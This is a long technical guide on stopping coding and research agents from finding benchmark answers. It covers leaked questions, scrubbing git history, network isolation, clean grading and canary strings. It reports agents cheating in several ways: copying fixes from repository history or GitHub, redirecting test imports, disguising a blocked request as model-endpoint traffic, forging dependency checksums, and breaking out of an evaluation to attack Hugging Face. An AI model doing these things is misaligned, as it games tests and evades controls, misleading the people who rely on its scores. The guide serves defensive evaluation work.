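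A dataset's release date can also be misleading. The Medbullets benchmark dates from 2025, but its questions had appeared on Twitter between April 2022 and December 2023. New questions can leak quickly if the benchmark is popular. Some of MedXpertQA's questions had already appeared in a research paper, and third parties had put copies of Humanity's Last Exam on Hugging Face within five months of its release.

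### An exposure check before release

The following check is for question sets. Benchmarks built from fixed bugs or past competitions don't need it because their solutions are usually public.

1. Write down where each question came from and when its answer first became public. Use the date of the original exam, post or article, not the date of the dataset.
2. Search for the wording of each question, and then for the wording together with the answer, in at least two search engines. Allow for small changes in the text. Li and colleagues found that exact matching missed copies, so they used a similarity score instead. Note whether each page has only the source material, the question without its answer, or both question and answer.
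3. Run at least two agents with different search tools on every question, with search on and with search off, and keep the logs. Checking only a sample is risky. If 3% of the answers are exposed, a random sample of 100 questions will contain about three of them, and about one such sample in twenty will contain none.
4. Flag each question that an agent answers correctly only when it can search, as Scale AI did for Humanity's Last Exam. Also flag every run in which the agent opened a page with the question's wording, whether or not its answer was right. Gemini Deep Research missed only three of its 100 MedQA questions without search, so Scale AI's comparison could have flagged at most three of the 60 with leaks.
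5. Have a person read the flagged logs. CAISI recommends reviewing transcripts when creating a benchmark or adopting one, and this also catches leaks that have nothing to do with the web. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident.
6. Block the pages that gave away answers and run the flagged questions again, several times with the pages open and several times with them blocked. A consistent drop shows that the agents were relying on those pages.
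7. Remove or rewrite the questions whose answers are exposed. If the benchmark tests search, a public source article is no reason to drop a question. Publish the number of questions removed, the date of the check, and the agents and search tools used.

Checking can itself spread the questions. Searching for a question along with its answer gives both to the search company, and Han and colleagues warn that published search logs can spread benchmark data further. For questions that must stay secret, it is safer to search for short phrases, leave out the answer and keep the logs private.

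Answers can also appear on the web after a check has found none. Scale AI filtered the searchable questions out of Humanity's Last Exam only after its first release, and the scores of leading models hardly changed. No check before the release could have found the copies that Han and colleagues counted, because other people uploaded them afterwards. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) concludes that nobody can certify a benchmark at release as free of contamination that agents acquire during a run, and that whoever publishes a score is in the best position to disclose such contamination. Evaluators therefore need to look for leaked pages in the logs of every run they report, even if the benchmark's designer found none.

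## Removing the fix from the repository and its history

A coding agent can often find an answer without the web. Benchmark builders usually copy a project's whole repository from GitHub and then reset the files to the base commit, which normally leaves the later commits on the disk.

### Why going back to an old commit deletes nothing

Git, the version-control program these projects use, saves a project as a series of commits. Each commit is a snapshot of all the files, with an author, a message and the identifier of the previous commit, called its parent. Git can follow these identifiers from any commit back to the start of the project, but not forward, because a commit has no record of what came after it.

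Git keeps track of the newest commits with references, which are named pointers. A branch is a reference that moves forward with each new commit. A tag normally stays where it is and often marks a release. A copied repository also has remote-tracking branches, which record where the server's branches pointed. A commit is reachable if git can get to it by following parent links from a reference.

As Gui explains, moving or deleting a reference changes which commits are reachable but doesn't delete any of them. Git also keeps a reflog, a record of where each reference used to point, and treats the commits listed there as still in use. Even a commit that nothing points to stays on disk until git clears out unreachable data, and by default git doesn't remove anything less than two weeks old. This keeps programmers from losing work by mistake, but it also preserves the fix in a benchmark repository.

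Suppose a project has five commits, C1 to C5. C4 fixes a bug, and C5 is a release tagged v1.1. The base commit is C3, the last one before the fix. The evaluator copies the repository and resets the main branch from C5 to C3. The files now match C3, and the plain log lists only C1, C2 and C3, so the repository looks clean, but removing C4 completely takes four more steps.

| After this step | What still leads to C4 |
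|---|---|
| Reset the main branch to C3 | The remote-tracking branch, the tag, the reflog, and git's saved pointer to the position before the reset |
| Delete the remote and its branches | The tag, the reflog and the saved pointer |
| Delete the tag | The reflog and the saved pointer |
| Clear the reflog and the saved pointer | No pointer, but C4 is still in git's storage |
| Delete unreachable data | Nothing |

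An agent can still read the fix after any of these steps except the last. After the first two, a routine listing of all branches and tags reveals it. After the fourth, the agent has to search git's raw storage, which some models in Gui's runs tried to do.

Git's storage format also makes the fix harder to find and delete. Git compresses its data and packs many objects into a single file, called a packfile. A text search of the `.git` folder for a line of the fix will therefore find nothing, even if the fix is there. Deleting packed data requires rewriting the packfile. The command `git prune` removes only objects stored individually, but nearly everything in a freshly copied repository is in a packfile. `git gc --prune=now` rewrites the packfile and drops unreachable data immediately.

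### The leak in SWE-bench Verified

In September 2025, Jacob Kahn of Meta reported in issue 465 on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents could see the future state of the repositories they were working on. In one run, Claude 4 Sonnet was given a task from pytest, a testing tool for Python. It looked through the repository's history and found later commits that fixed the bug it was meant to fix. A comment on Hacker News quotes the agent as then writing that the bug was "already identified and fixed in later versions of pytest", so it needed to apply the same fix.

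SWE-bench's developers had tried to prevent this. One of them wrote in the same discussion that they had believed their code hid later history, but that it did not. The team corrected the code and began distributing new containers without the relevant commits. Another member said that the team had read many trajectories but that only recent models seemed to exploit the gap.

In the same Hacker News discussion, a member of the team estimated that the problem had affected very few agents, and only a few runs by each. Another commenter pointed out that the team had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check existing trajectories.

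CAISI's later check gives the estimate some support. It covered 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with one run per task for each of five models. In two runs, OpenAI's o3 read a newer version of the code and used it to pass. CAISI says o3 got such code from GitHub or a newer release of the package, so these runs aren't evidence that the local history leaked the fix. Opus 4 saw later commits but, as far as CAISI could tell, never the reference fix. CAISI found neither behavior in the other three models (GPT-5, o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1-0528). It warns that its detector may have missed cases, and all five models date from 2025.

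The repaired containers appear to be sound. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train coding agents, found the SWE-bench Verified images clean. But this kind of repair reaches only people who download the new images. Epoch AI, for example, had built its own registry of 2,290 SWE-bench images. Its current SWE-bench Verified setup removes all history after the original issue each time it starts a container, so it works with images of any age.

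### The same leak in later benchmarks

SWE-Bench Pro, also released in 2025, had the same flaw. Users reported it in issues 7 and 93 on the benchmark's GitHub page, and according to issue 93, the company Poolside AI had reproduced it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit separate from CAISI, also ran into it. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the original setup gave the agent the full history and only reset the files to the base commit. This setup corresponds to the first row of the table in the example above.

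Datacurve audited SWE-Bench Pro runs by newer models in May 2026. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each took the fix from the repository's history in more than 12% of the runs reviewed, and that most other models ignored it.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores in the public SWE-Bench Pro containers with their scores in cleaned ones. Opus 4.6 scored 57.45% in the public containers and 50.58% in the cleaned ones. GPT-5.4's score fell by 3.32 points, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to Claude, and the other models' scores hardly changed. The drop for Opus 4.6 is smaller than the share of runs in which Datacurve caught it copying. The two teams used different harnesses, but part of the difference is probably because the model copied some fixes it could have worked out itself.

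A leak fixed in one benchmark can remain in a closely related one. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the code for building SWE-bench Multilingual's containers removed later history from the Python repositories, but in other languages it only deleted the link to the server, which left the later commits in place. Some task descriptions mentioned a pull request number, which agents could use to find the commit with the fix.

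*Claw-SWE-Bench* then ran eight models on the 300 tasks with the same harness, before and after a proper cleaning. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. None scored higher afterwards. If the cleaning had made no difference, random variation should have raised some of the scores.

A benchmark built from a company's private code can leak in the same way. Superconductor, which sells a workspace for coding agents, tests agents on ten of its own merged pull requests. Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, describes an audit of 339 runs that found the agent had retrieved the real solution in 49. It reused the solution directly in 32 runs and relied on it without direct copying in the other 17. Twelve of the 49 involved GitHub's search or command-line tools, and the rest came from git history and fetched branches. These solutions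 had never been public, so keeping a benchmark private doesn't prevent leaks if the repository contains the answers.

SWE-Bench Pro's public containers still had the history leak when Liu and colleagues checked them. A revised version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), has since repaired or retired 480 of the 731 public tasks and introduced a locked protocol for running them. The original tasks also had other faults. In July 2026 OpenAI, which had earlier urged evaluators to switch to SWE-Bench Pro from SWE-bench Verified, estimated that about 30% of them were broken.

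### How the leak spoils training

Developers also train models in containers like these. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes whatever it did in successful runs more likely. For coding agents, success usually means passing the hidden tests. If the fix is in the container, copying it earns the same reward as working it out and takes much less effort.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model Qwen3-32B in containers that still held the later commits. As training went on, the developers counted more phrases typical of history lookups, such as `git log --all`, in the model's trajectories. This count is a crude measure, because the same command can be part of honest work and a lookup may find nothing. The developers switched to the repaired SWE-bench images for evaluation, applied the same repair to their own training images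 and checked repeatedly that their model no longer exploited the history.

Liu and colleagues found a much clearer pattern, with the share of runs in which their model looked past the base commit rising from about 5% to 99% by step 200 of training. The lookups added about 0.30 to mean reward, on a scale where a solved task earns 1. A developer watching only the reward would have thought the model was rapidly getting better at programming.

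Gui found that nearly every model tested tried to recover the fix even from a cleaned repository, and argues that the models learned to do this in leaky training environments. A SWE-bench team member made a similar guess about why only recent models used the gap. The two training experiments show that models can learn this behaviour, but not that commercial models did learn it this way, since their training environments are not public.

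### Copies outside the history

Git tracks only the files that programmers have added to it. A container also has installed packages, build output and caches, and cleaning the history doesn't change any of these.

In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on several kinds of task, including CodeWorld, a set in which the agent must add a whole feature to an existing program. In one early run, the model took the feature's code from a copy left in the container in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and 42.84% of rewarded attempts.

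The copies were in the folder where Python assembles a package before installing it, in duplicates of the source code, in wheels (the archive files in which Python packages are distributed) and in the cache of the package manager Conda. In one case, the model copied the finished implementation from the assembly folder into the folder where it was supposed to write its own. On FeatureBench, a test set with similar tasks, the model recovered the code from a parallel source folder and then only had to repair some import errors.

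Zhang and colleagues removed the git history that exposed fixes, along with the build output, the installed copies of the target projects and the parallel folders. They also isolated the test files and restored them before scoring so that an agent could not change them.

A newer copy of the library can cause trouble even if the agent never reads its code. In CAISI's runs, o3 sometimes added a file that changes how Python starts up, to try to make the tests import a more recently installed version instead of the code it was supposed to fix. This never worked, but it might in a harness that runs the tests in the agent's own container.

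Ordinary tools, such as the newer copy of jq in Cursor's audit, are easy to overlook because nobody installs them as part of the task. Some tools also contain other projects' code. Python's package installer, pip, includes its own copy of requests, a library for web access that is one of the 12 projects in SWE-bench. If the container for an old requests bug has a recent version of pip, that copy may include the repaired function.

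### A single commit or the old history

The evaluator can clean the history in two main ways. One is to give the agent a fresh repository whose only commit is the base version of the code. The other is to keep the base commit and its ancestors and delete everything else. In the five-commit example, the agent would see one commit in the first case and C1 to C3 in the second.

CAIS and Cursor both use a single commit, and so does the default harness in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026). The main advantage is that it's easy to check, because any second commit is a mistake. It also removes answers contained in earlier commits. That paper describes a bug in bluemonday, a Go package that strips dangerous code from web pages. In a variant of the harness that kept the full history, the agent searched for the number of an earlier issue and found a commit with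 exactly the change it needed. Its patch followed that commit almost line for line. The agent's last message mentioned "the fix pattern used before", which suggests that the commit was older than the bug. If so, deleting only the later history would have left that commit in place.

It is debatable whether that is a leak. The bug was a regression, meaning something that once worked had broken again. A maintainer would look up how the project had handled it before, and Ludwig and colleagues' rule allows an agent to do the same. A benchmark that hides the old commits makes such a bug harder to fix than it is in practice.

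A single commit also has other costs:

- The agent can't find out when a bug appeared or why somebody wrote a line the way they did.
- If the issue refers to an earlier commit by its identifier, the agent can't look it up.
- Some projects work out their version number from git tags, so their builds can fail or give a wrong version. CAIS and Cursor put the original history back before scoring, which lets tests that depend on it run normally.

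Pruned history avoids most of these problems. Removing later commits doesn't change the identifiers of earlier ones, because each identifier depends only on the commit itself and what came before it. Rajendhran chose this form so that the agents could still use git as they would in real work. For some benchmarks it's the only option. *SWE-Time* (2026) includes tasks that require the agent to work from a regression report and search the project's history. It creates a separate repository that ends at a cutoff chosen for each task and keeps the original commit identifiers.

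Deleting commits by date can miss a fix written on a side branch before the issue was reported. For example, a developer might fix a bug on Monday, a user might report it on Wednesday, and the project might merge the fix on Friday. A filter that deletes everything after Wednesday would keep Monday's commit if the copy includes that branch. Keeping only the base commit and its ancestors removes the fix.

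None of these teams compared the two forms directly, so it is unclear how much a single commit lowers scores. CAIS's results don't suggest a large drop. With a single commit and GitHub blocked, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% on SWE-Bench Pro (Anthropic had reported 53.4%) and Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% (Anthropic had reported 51.6%). But CAIS used a different harness, which could hide an effect of several points.

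For a benchmark of ordinary bug fixes, a single commit seems the better default, because a mistake in pruning can expose the whole answer. Pruned history is worth the extra checking when the tasks include many regressions or when the benchmark is meant to measure work in a long-lived codebase.

Some evaluators leave the history in place and ban the commands that read it. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) disables `git log` and `git show` where the agent's settings allow it, and otherwise fails any successful run that used either command. A ban is simple, but it would have failed many legitimate runs in Rajendhran's audit, where all 339 agents used git, most commonly to read the log, and only 49 retrieved the solution. It also leaves the fix on the disk, where an agent could read it in some other way.

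### A cleaning procedure

The steps below apply to training containers as well as test containers.

1. Keep a full copy of the repository outside the container. Write down the identifiers of the base commit and the fix, along with a few distinctive lines from the reference patch and the hidden tests.
2. Build the agent's repository from nothing instead of deleting from the full copy. For a single commit, copy the files of the base version into an empty folder, without the old `.git` folder, and create a new repository there. For pruned history, create an empty repository and fetch only the base commit and its ancestors. Don't use a plain `git clone` from a folder on the same disk, because it can copy all of git's storage, including unreachable commits.
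3. If you have to clean an existing repository, follow the order of the table above. Delete the remotes, then every branch, tag or other reference that could lead to a later commit. Clear the saved pointers and the whole reflog, and only then run `git gc --prune=now`. Run any earlier, it will keep whatever a remaining pointer still leads to.
4. Do the same for submodules, which are repositories nested inside the main one. Make sure that the cleaned repository doesn't borrow data from another one on the same disk, as git's "alternates" feature allows.
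5. Install the project so that Python, or whichever language it uses, runs the agent's working files directly and not a second copy. Delete build folders, package archives, installer caches, temporary copies of the repository and anything left over from earlier test runs.
6. Use tools and dependencies from before the fix wherever the task allows. If the program under repair is also installed as a tool, remove it or replace it with a version that still has the bug. Look for copies inside other packages too.
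7. Keep the original history and the hidden tests out of the container until the agent has finished. CAIS moves the history to a hidden folder in the same container, which an agent that scans the whole disk could find. CAIS itself warns that its fixes may not be comprehensive.

### Checking the result

The checks should run in the finished container, with the same permissions as the agent. A check during the build can miss a copy that a later installation step brings back.

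The first check is to list every commit in git's storage, including unreachable ones, and compare the list with what should be there. Looking up the fix by its identifier should then produce an error. This lookup can miss copies, because projects often copy a fix to an older release branch, where it becomes a new commit with a different identifier. Searching for distinctive lines from the patch and the tests will catch such copies. The search has to go through git to read the compressed data, and it should also cover the rest of the disk, including the contents of archives. If a line turns up in an ancestor of the base commit, as it may for a regression, a person has to decide whether the agent should see it.

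The next check is to try to reproduce the bug with every installed copy of the program. Any copy that works correctly contains the fix. Jain's jq case would have failed this check.

Cleaning the repository may also have damaged the task. The hidden tests should still fail on the base version and pass with the reference patch applied. If a build now reports the wrong version number or a test depends on history that was removed, the model will lose points for the evaluator's mistake.

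A final check is to have a capable agent look for the fix by any means inside the container, and then read its log. The agent may try places that the evaluator overlooked, whereas searches for known strings find only the copies that somebody thought of. Normal runs need an audit too. After the cleanup, Rajendhran's team repeated the runs and found no trace of the merged solution, or of any commit made after the starting point, in the logs. Two agents noticed that the history had been cut off and tried to fetch more of it. Cleaning a repository can't prevent such a download, so the team had also blocked access to GitHub.

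## Restricting network access during the run

*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, tested Claude Opus 5 on its 642 tasks with the network open. The agent contacted code hosts, the sites that store public repositories, in 32 runs and downloaded the repository that the task came from in 25. The rate was far higher on the original SWE-Bench Pro, where one frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved.

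Evaluators can restrict the network in several ways, and each has its own costs and gaps.

| Regime | What it stops | What it breaks | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Nothing | Nothing | Code hosts, benchmark copies, write-ups, newer releases |
| Blocklist | The listed sites | Legitimate uses of those sites, such as reading release notes | Unlisted mirrors, write-ups, newer releases |
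| Allowlist of package registries | Code hosts, benchmark copies, write-ups | Reading documentation online, and installations that need other sites | Newer releases that contain the fix |
| Model endpoint only | All websites and registries | Package installation, and tests that need the network | Web search on the model provider's servers, unless it is off |
| Fixed document collection | The live web | Tests of live browsing | Copies of the questions inside the collection |

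None of these regimes prevents recall from training, as Ludwig and colleagues' runs with the network off showed.

### Blocking named sites

A blocklist suits tasks that need most of the web. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) uses one for a benchmark from the security company Snyk. In each of the 307 tasks, the agent must upgrade a vulnerable library without breaking the project that depends on it. The agent has to download newer packages, and a careful engineer would also read changelogs and migration guides.

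The team therefore left the package registries and most of the web open. It blocked GitHub and three services that serve files from GitHub repositories: jsDelivr, raw.githack and Sourcegraph. It also left GitHub's command-line tool out of the container and set matching rules for Claude Code's page-fetching tool, which might otherwise have bypassed the block.

Blocking GitHub had side effects. The agent couldn't read the release notes that many projects publish there, and the team had to install in advance the files that Gradle, a Java build tool, normally downloads from the site. The team also exempted two repositories from the block because they needed GitHub during setup. For those two, only the page-fetching tool blocks GitHub addresses, so a shell command could presumably still reach the site.

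The main weakness of a blocklist is that it leaves open any site nobody thought to block. Mirrors such as Sourcegraph and jsDelivr are easy to overlook, and there may be others.

Blocking the main code hosts can prevent much of the leakage. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of SWE-Bench Pro that blocks a list of domains and hides test files. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and only 15 failures became passes.

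### Allowing only package registries

An allowlist blocks every site that isn't on it, so a forgotten site stays blocked. Jain's strict harness denies all network access by default and sends package requests through a proxy, an intermediary server that passes on requests to listed registries and blocks everything else. Jain calls this a best-effort control. Some models' scores fell by more than ten points under the strict harness.

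The agent can still get the answer from the registry. Suppose the agent's task is to fix a bug in version 2.4.0 of a Python library, and the project fixed it in version 2.4.1. The agent can download 2.4.1 from the registry, unpack it and compare it with the repository. The comparison will show the fix, along with any other changes in the release, and the agent doesn't need to contact a code host. The download looks like a normal installation in the network log.

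The proxy can't prevent this if it checks only where a connection goes. As Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Grades the Agent?*, allowing a domain gives the agent access to the whole service behind it.

How much this matters depends on the task. A web application that isn't published as a package has no newer release on a registry, although other packages may include parts of its code. In VulnBump, installing a newer release is the task, so it is not a leak. But SWE-bench and its successors include many popular libraries, and for those an agent with access to an open registry can get the answer with one command.

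Evaluators who need a package registry can run their own copy that contains only packages published before the base commit. A date limit is safer than removing just the library under test, because another package may include the repaired code. The server has to enforce the limit, since an agent can change its own package manager's settings. The copy should also block uploads, so that one run can't leave information there for another.

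### Allowing only the model

Many coding tasks need no network access once their packages are installed. If the program that calls the model runs outside the container, the container can be offline. Agent programs such as Claude Code often run inside the container, which then needs one connection, to the model provider's API (the interface for sending requests to the model).

That connection can carry more than the model's replies, because providers also offer web search, code execution and file storage through their APIs. If a search runs on the provider's servers, its traffic never passes through the evaluator's firewall or proxy, so an agent in a closed container may still be able to search the whole web. Blocklists and registry allowlists have the same gap.

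Houlamy and colleagues' SplitBench framework handles this with a relay, a small program between the agent and the provider. By default, the relay forwards only requests for the model's output and refuses the other services. It also adds the account credentials itself, so the agent never holds a key it could use elsewhere.

Closing the network can break some tasks. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on Epoch's systems, typically because package versions are incompatible or the tests need the network. Leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, if a model solved every other task and none of these. The real effect is probably much smaller. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, GPT-5 Mini's score would go from 59.9% to 59.8% without these 16 tasks.

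Other evidence also suggests that agents can do most coding work without free access to the web. Houlamy and colleagues ran two agents twice on 180 tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, in the original setup and in SplitBench, which allowed only the domains each task needed and turned off the providers' web search.

| Agent | Tasks passed in the original setup | Tasks passed in SplitBench |
|---|---|---|
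| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 121 and 120 | 118 and 125 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 142 and 142 | 140 and 134 |

These differences are small, and one of them favours SplitBench. The two setups also used different grading, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of network access.

### Searching a fixed collection of documents

For research questions, an evaluator can replace the live web with a saved collection of pages. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) does this for BrowseComp. Its main purpose is to make comparisons fair and repeatable, since commercial search services change over time and don't reveal how they choose results. A fixed collection also prevents anyone from adding a copy of the benchmark after the evaluator has checked the pages.

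The team started with BrowseComp's 1,266 questions and gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer, asking it to find web pages that supported every part of the question. It produced no usable evidence for 124 questions, and for another 137 the team failed to download one or more of the pages it cited. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the rest and looking for missing evidence. They kept 830 questions.

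The team also added pages to make the search difficult. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the team saved up to 100 Google results for each. After the team removed duplicates, the collection had 100,195 documents. On average, each question has about six documents with evidence and 76 that may look relevant but don't support the answer.

The saved pages could include a leaked copy of the benchmark, since a web search can return one. But the evaluator can check saved pages for copies once, before any agent runs, which isn't possible with live search.

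The method loses about a third of the original questions. The missing ones may be harder than average, because o3 or the annotators couldn't document many of them. The agent also searches far fewer pages than it would on the web, and the team chose those pages with the benchmark's questions in mind.

The search tool still has a large effect on the score. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, a standard keyword search, and 70.1% with a tool that matches text by meaning. Scores are therefore comparable only if all agents use the same tool. In the main tests, the tool returned just the first 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, this limit cut off the answer in every document that contained it.

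Researchers were still using BrowseComp-Plus in November 2026, and some have moved its questions to larger collections. *CORE* (2026) describes one version in which agents search ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token web collection built independently of the benchmark. This makes the search less artificial, but a collection that large is harder to check for copies of the questions.

### The locked protocol of SWE-Bench Pro V2

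*SWE-Bench Pro V2* combines a closed network with a separate grading step. Its team calls this the locked protocol. A run goes as follows.

1. The harness prepares the container with the network open. The container's git history doesn't include the fix.
2. Before the agent starts, the harness closes the network except for the address of the model endpoint.
3. The harness also turns off web tools that run outside the container. These include Claude Code's web tools and the hosted search in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
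4. The agent works for up to 49 minutes. The harness then saves its changes to the repository as a patch.
5. The harness applies the patch to a fresh copy of the original container, restores the test files and runs the hidden tests. The network is open again at this point, because 32 of the tasks download packages during testing.
6. If the tests give a different result in the agent's own container, the harness repeats the clean test twice and takes the majority of the three clean results.
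7. The team checks the patch for forged dependencies, and the trajectory for successful downloads and changes to package folders.

The locked protocol stopped all contact with code hosts. In one run, Google's Gemini tried to reach the Go module proxy, which supplies libraries for Go programs, by disguising its request as traffic to the model endpoint. The network rules blocked the request, but a weaker filter might have accepted it because of the name it carried. SplitBench's proxy guards against this by rejecting connections that use an allowed name but lead to another host or to an internal address.

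Closing the network also led some agents to fake libraries that they needed but couldn't download. In three tasks, Gemini invented entries in the files that record the checksums of Go libraries, or changed the container's stored copies of libraries. Opus 5 and Inkling, an open-weight model, forged a library version and a checksum to go with it. All these solutions passed in the agent's own container but failed in the clean one, because the forged files were not part of the patch.

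A programmer without a connection might also write a temporary stand-in for a missing library to keep working, but the submitted patch would then depend on something that doesn't exist. Evaluators can make this less likely by installing every library the reference patch needs and telling the agent it has no network. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 team added facts of this kind to five task descriptions.

Step 5 may still leave a gap because the tests run the agent's code with the network open, and the patch itself could download a fixed release. The team's listed patch checks look for forged dependencies, not for code that downloads something. SplitBench keeps the network closed during testing and excludes tasks that can't work without it. Another solution would be to download the test packages for the 32 tasks in advance.

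### What grading in a clean container catches

The original SWE-Bench Pro harness ran the hidden tests in the container that the agent had just used. It restored the test files but not the programs that ran them. To show the danger, the V2 team wrote a script that got full marks without changing any source code, by replacing the Python program with one that always reported success.

Many other benchmarks share this weakness. According to Houlamy and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OpenAI's SWE-Lancer grade the work in the agent's own environment, while SWE-bench and DeepSWE apply the agent's patch in a separate container.

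Grading in a clean environment also catches unintentional mistakes. VulnBump tests each upgrade in a new container with empty package caches and uses the strict installation command that an automated build would use. Thirty of Claude Code's attempts failed this installation step, and 19 of those passed every other check. In one project, the agent installed packages with a special option but didn't save that option, so the upgrade worked only in the agent's own session.

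A clean container still has to run the agent's code, which may tamper with the result. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) rebuild each program from its source and run it under a restricted account that can't read the expected outputs or change the score. They added such checks after attacking their own graders. In an early version, a program left running in the background could overwrite the score with a pass.

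SplitBench goes further and keeps the expected answers out of the test container. The container returns only the values that the agent's code produced, and a separate program compares them with the answers. Houlamy and colleagues tried 429 attacks on the grading of their 180 converted tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of the attacks, and SplitBench accepted none.

Clean grading doesn't stop an agent from passing with a copied fix, so it can't replace restrictions on what the agent can access. In another experiment by Houlamy and colleagues, agents tried to pass SplitBench's tasks without solving them. Twelve of their successes relied only on public answers that the agents had remembered or found online.

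### Tasks that need the live web

CAISI chooses its rules by weighing how often agents use the internet legitimately against how often they misuse it. It now runs coding evaluations fully offline. In security evaluations, agents may install packages and visit approved domains. Installing packages was their most common use of the internet in CAISI's logs.

Restricting network access is the sensible default for benchmarks built from public bugs, because the packages can be installed in the container beforehand and the web adds little of use to the agent apart from the answer. A security task may need a tool that nobody foresaw, which is a good reason to allow wider access.

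Some tasks make little sense offline. Multi-step SWE tests agents on long chains of programming work. In 56 of its 69 tasks, agents can connect only to the model. The other 13 tasks allow public network access and ask agents to move old software to newer versions of its programming language or framework. Multi-step SWE reports these migration tasks as a separate group, so readers can exclude them. Across all nine models, agents completed 13.9% of their attempts at migration tasks, compared with 2.9% to 15.0% in the other groups. The groups differ in too many ways for these figures to show whether open access helped.

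Restricting network access is hardest for benchmarks of web research. A fixed collection can test whether an agent chooses good queries and combines evidence from several pages, but not whether it copes with a real search engine, a site that fails to load or news published that morning. *CAFE* (2026), which studies how to train search agents, describes live search as more realistic but harder to control and reproduce.

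A fixed collection of saved pages is better for comparing models, because every agent gets the same pages and the same search tool. Testing a complete research product requires the live web. The evaluator can block known copies of the benchmark and review the logs for others. The evaluator should also publish the test date, since the web will have changed by the next test. Running both tests would show whether a model that does well on the saved pages also does well on the live web.

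### Testing and monitoring the isolation

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the benchmark scored them (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Evaluators therefore can't assume that a container's settings will isolate it. They need to test the isolation before the first run and monitor it during every run.

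*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out that when a known trick fails on a repeat attempt, this shows only that one route is closed, and the same information may be available by another. For example, an evaluator who blocks GitHub's website and confirms that the old download command fails still does not know whether the information is available through mirrors, registries or hosted search.

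Agents can help with some of this testing. Houlamy and colleagues told their attacking agents not to escape the container or attack the relay and proxy, because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped the work. They reviewed those parts of the code separately. The team's finding that no attack succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench is therefore evidence about the grading, not the network isolation.

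The following checks cover the leaks described above. They should run inside the finished container, under the same account as the agent.

- Try to reach a code host, a mirror, a dataset host and an ordinary website. Try numerical addresses as well as names, since some filters check only names.
- Ask the model to use each web tool that its provider offers, and confirm that the request fails.
- If a registry is open, ask for the newest release of the library under test. The registry should refuse or return a version that still has the bug.
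- Try to reach the containers of other runs and the evaluator's own systems, including the storage that holds answers and results.
- Confirm that the model endpoint works and that the reference patch still passes. Otherwise a fault in the network setup will look like a failure by the model.

Evaluators should repeat these checks whenever they update the harness, the agent program or the container, because an update can add a new web tool or reset a network rule. They should also run the checks separately for every task with an exemption. For instance, a test of VulnBump's ordinary containers would not cover the two repositories that can still reach GitHub.

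Monitoring covers the routes that testing missed. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, according to Chaos Labs' *Capture the Flag*. An alert on unexpected connections might have revealed the April incident months sooner.

The record of connections has to be kept outside the agent's container, where the agent can't change it. SplitBench's relay keeps its own log of every request to the model, and the framework treats the agent's transcript as untrusted. A proxy can log other traffic, including each connection's destination, its time and whether the proxy allowed it. If a run reaches an address that should be closed, the evaluator should stop that run and pause the others until the cause is clear.

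Refused connections are also worth reviewing. Repeated requests to a code host suggest that the agent was looking for the fix, while repeated requests for an ordinary package suggest that the container lacks something the task needs. CAISI plans to keep monitoring attempted internet use so that it can adjust its rules if they allow too much cheating or make models look weaker than they are.

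## Keeping answers private, encrypted, marked or new

Benchmark designers can't make everyone who runs their benchmark restrict network access, but they can protect the answers. They can mark the files that contain the answers, encrypt those files, keep them on a private server, or write tasks whose answers nobody has published. Most of these protections date from when the main worry was training contamination, and several do little against an agent that can browse.

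### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random identifier that the designer puts in every file of a benchmark. Ordinary text won't contain it by chance, so a developer can search the training data for it and drop any document that contains it. The best-known canary string is from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), each BIG-bench task contains the string so that researchers can detect whether a model has trained on it. If a model can write out the string, it was probably trained on files that contained it.

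That test doesn't always identify the source. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes filtering on two strings, from BIG-bench and the Alignment Research Center, that other benchmarks also embed. A model that can reproduce BIG-bench's string may therefore have been trained on a different benchmark, or on a web page about canaries. A designer can avoid this ambiguity by using two strings, a shared one that developers already filter on and a new one that appears nowhere else.

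A canary works only if developers look for it and exclude the data it marks. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) says a canary is useless against a developer who wants the benchmark in the training data. BIG-bench included a canary string, but *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI still found the benchmark too compromised to use.

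The string is also easily lost when people copy the questions. Someone may leave it out when pasting a single question into a forum, printing one in a paper or converting the dataset to another format. An agent's log may contain the whole question without the string if the harness gives the agent only the instructions.

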